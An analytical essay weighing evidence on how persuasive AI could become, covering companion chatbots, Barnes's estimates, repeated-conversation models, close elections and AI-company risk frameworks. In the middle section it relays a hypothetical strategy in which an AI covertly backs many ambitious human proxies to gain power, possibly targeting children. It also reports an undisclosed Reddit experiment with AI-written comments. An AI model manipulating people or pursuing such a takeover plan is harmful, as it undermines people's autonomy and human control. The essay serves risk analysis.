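Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect AI to become more persuasive as people form lasting relationships with it. They imagine a virtual romantic partner asking a user about last night's political debate, then gently casting doubt on one of the candidates. They cite Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its developers found that sessions averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine when people text each other. Burtell and Woodside worry that an AI able to persuade millions of people directly, without ideas having to spread from person to person, could change mass opinion quickly and contribute to a loss of human control over the future.

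Long sessions show that people enjoy an AI's company, but not that they adopt its opinions. The essay also relies heavily on personalised messages, but in the large British experiments, using information about the person added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect. One of the essay's own examples shows that people are hard to steer even when they respond. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded safer food instead.

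Barnes argues more carefully that a persuader doesn't need to change someone permanently in one sitting, as long as that person trusts it above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. In 2021 she estimated the chances that someone could build three kinds of persuasive AI, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. She gave 15% to an AI that could win such trust from about half of people, even after a warning that it might be lying; 30% to a companion with the influence of an opinionated partner; and 30% to an assistant that people allow to filter most of their information. She called the numbers "very made-up". She also thought the danger from such systems was perhaps a tenth as large as that from AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

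*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* avoids the problem of mass persuasion altogether. Its author argues that an AI could choose ambitious people as its proxies and help them to power, as Lenin and Bonaparte rose without any AI. Most would fail, so it should back many at once. If each had a 1% chance, and their chances were independent, a hundred of them would give

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Their chances would not be independent, though, because the first proxy to get caught would put everyone on guard against the rest. The historical leaders also had armies and police, and coercion is not one of the existing persuasion channels. Most importantly, a dictator can rule people whose values haven't changed. The post is rather cautious about values. It says that adults are hard to convert because they already hold competing ideas, that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and official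 adoption, and that an AI could target children if adults proved too difficult to manipulate.

### From paid participants to ordinary users

Using the AI experiments to make predictions about values requires assuming that an effect on one kind of answer carries over to another. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on petitions make even the step from opinions to actions doubtful. A value is broader than an opinion or an action, so it should be even harder to infer from one answer about one policy.

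The people in the experiments had also agreed to have the conversations, usually for money. A little evidence comes from people who hadn't agreed. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their views and mark the comments that succeed. Members marked 17% of the AI's general comments and 18% of its personalised ones, compared with a human baseline of 3%.

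These people weren't paid, which makes the result useful, though the study is hard to defend because nobody had asked for their consent. But they had come to the forum to hear the other side. Another commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says the forum may attract people who expect careful arguments to change their minds. The researchers also left out more than half of the posts, which had disappeared by the time of the analysis. And we can't tell from a mark given to a good reply what the person thought a month later.

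People may also not keep returning to a chatbot. Of the 2,644 people who registered for *Talk2AI*, an Italian study of repeated conversations, only 814 completed all four weekly sessions. But each session required them to discuss an assigned subject at length, which is much more of a chore than asking a chatbot an everyday question.

### Twelve conversations instead of one

In the experiments with expert persuaders, a single conversation with the AI left a shift of 1.9 points, typically measured ten months later. If someone had such a conversation every month for a year, the lasting effect would depend on how much each repeat added.

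| What each further conversation adds | Lasting shift after twelve |
|---|---|
| As much as the first | 22.8 points |
| 80% as much as the one before | 8.8 points |
| Half as much as the one before | 3.8 points |
| Nothing | 1.9 points |

A shift of 22.8 points would turn many opponents of a policy into supporters, while one of 1.9 would be hard to notice in any one person. The starting figure is also uncertain, and its confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points widens the possible range to between 0.4 and almost 40. I would guess the true shift is nearer the bottom of the table, because few good arguments would be left by the twelfth conversation about the same policy. A persuader who tried to change someone's general outlook, discussing a different subject each time, might not run out of arguments so soon.

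Barnes's point about coming back allows for a large effect even if almost nothing lasts. Suppose a conversation shifts an opinion by 12.9 points and 40% of that remains a month later, roughly what the earlier British experiments found. If each monthly conversation has its full effect on top of whatever remains, the shift just after each one approaches

12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points,

and it falls to 8.6 just before the next. If each conversation merely restores the original effect, the shift moves between 12.9 and about 5 points. In both cases the person's opinion stays well away from where it would otherwise be, for as long as she keeps talking to the AI, and most of the difference goes when she stops. That would not be a lasting change of values. While it continued, a pollster might be unable to tell it from one.

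No trial yet shows which of these patterns holds. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. *Talk2AI* comes closest, with 770 participants who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. But everyone talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group. The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies in whatever the person argued, instead of giving them a position to defend, so the conversations didn't all push in one direction. To measure whether the effects accumulate, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one, four or twelve conversations with an AI that always argued the same side, and question them months after the last.

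### Close contests

Small shifts can matter without changing anybody's values. Suppose a million people vote and one side is about to win by 505,000 votes to 495,000. If 5,001 of its voters switch, it loses. A persuader who can reach 100,000 of those voters has to change the minds of about one in twenty, and the easiest to persuade are those who barely care which side wins.

Whether persuading one person in twenty is realistic depends on the contest. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact late in an American general election persuades one voter in 800. At that rate, the persuader would need to reach four million people, which is more than the whole electorate in this example. In a referendum on an unfamiliar question, AI might well persuade one in twenty, unless the other side used AI too.

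### What campaigns have done with AI so far

According to Simon and Altay, most American campaign teams that used AI in the 2024 elections used it for tasks like drafting emails and organising events. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations have since reportedly begun using it to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Such conversations are much closer to what worked in the experiments.

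Even a very persuasive AI may still have trouble reaching the people it is meant to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues expect online platforms to check more strictly who is using them as AI becomes more powerful. If the AI does reach people, labeling its messages as AI-written may not protect them, since such labels didn't make messages less persuasive in the research Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

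### How AI companies treat the risk

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. In 2023, OpenAI's first framework for managing such risks tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and AI systems acting on their own. In April 2025 the company took persuasion off the list and said it would deal with it in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

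Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. It set a threshold for models that could substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The definition refers to change over the course of a person's interactions with the model, so it could include an effect that built up over many conversations, if the resulting harm was severe.
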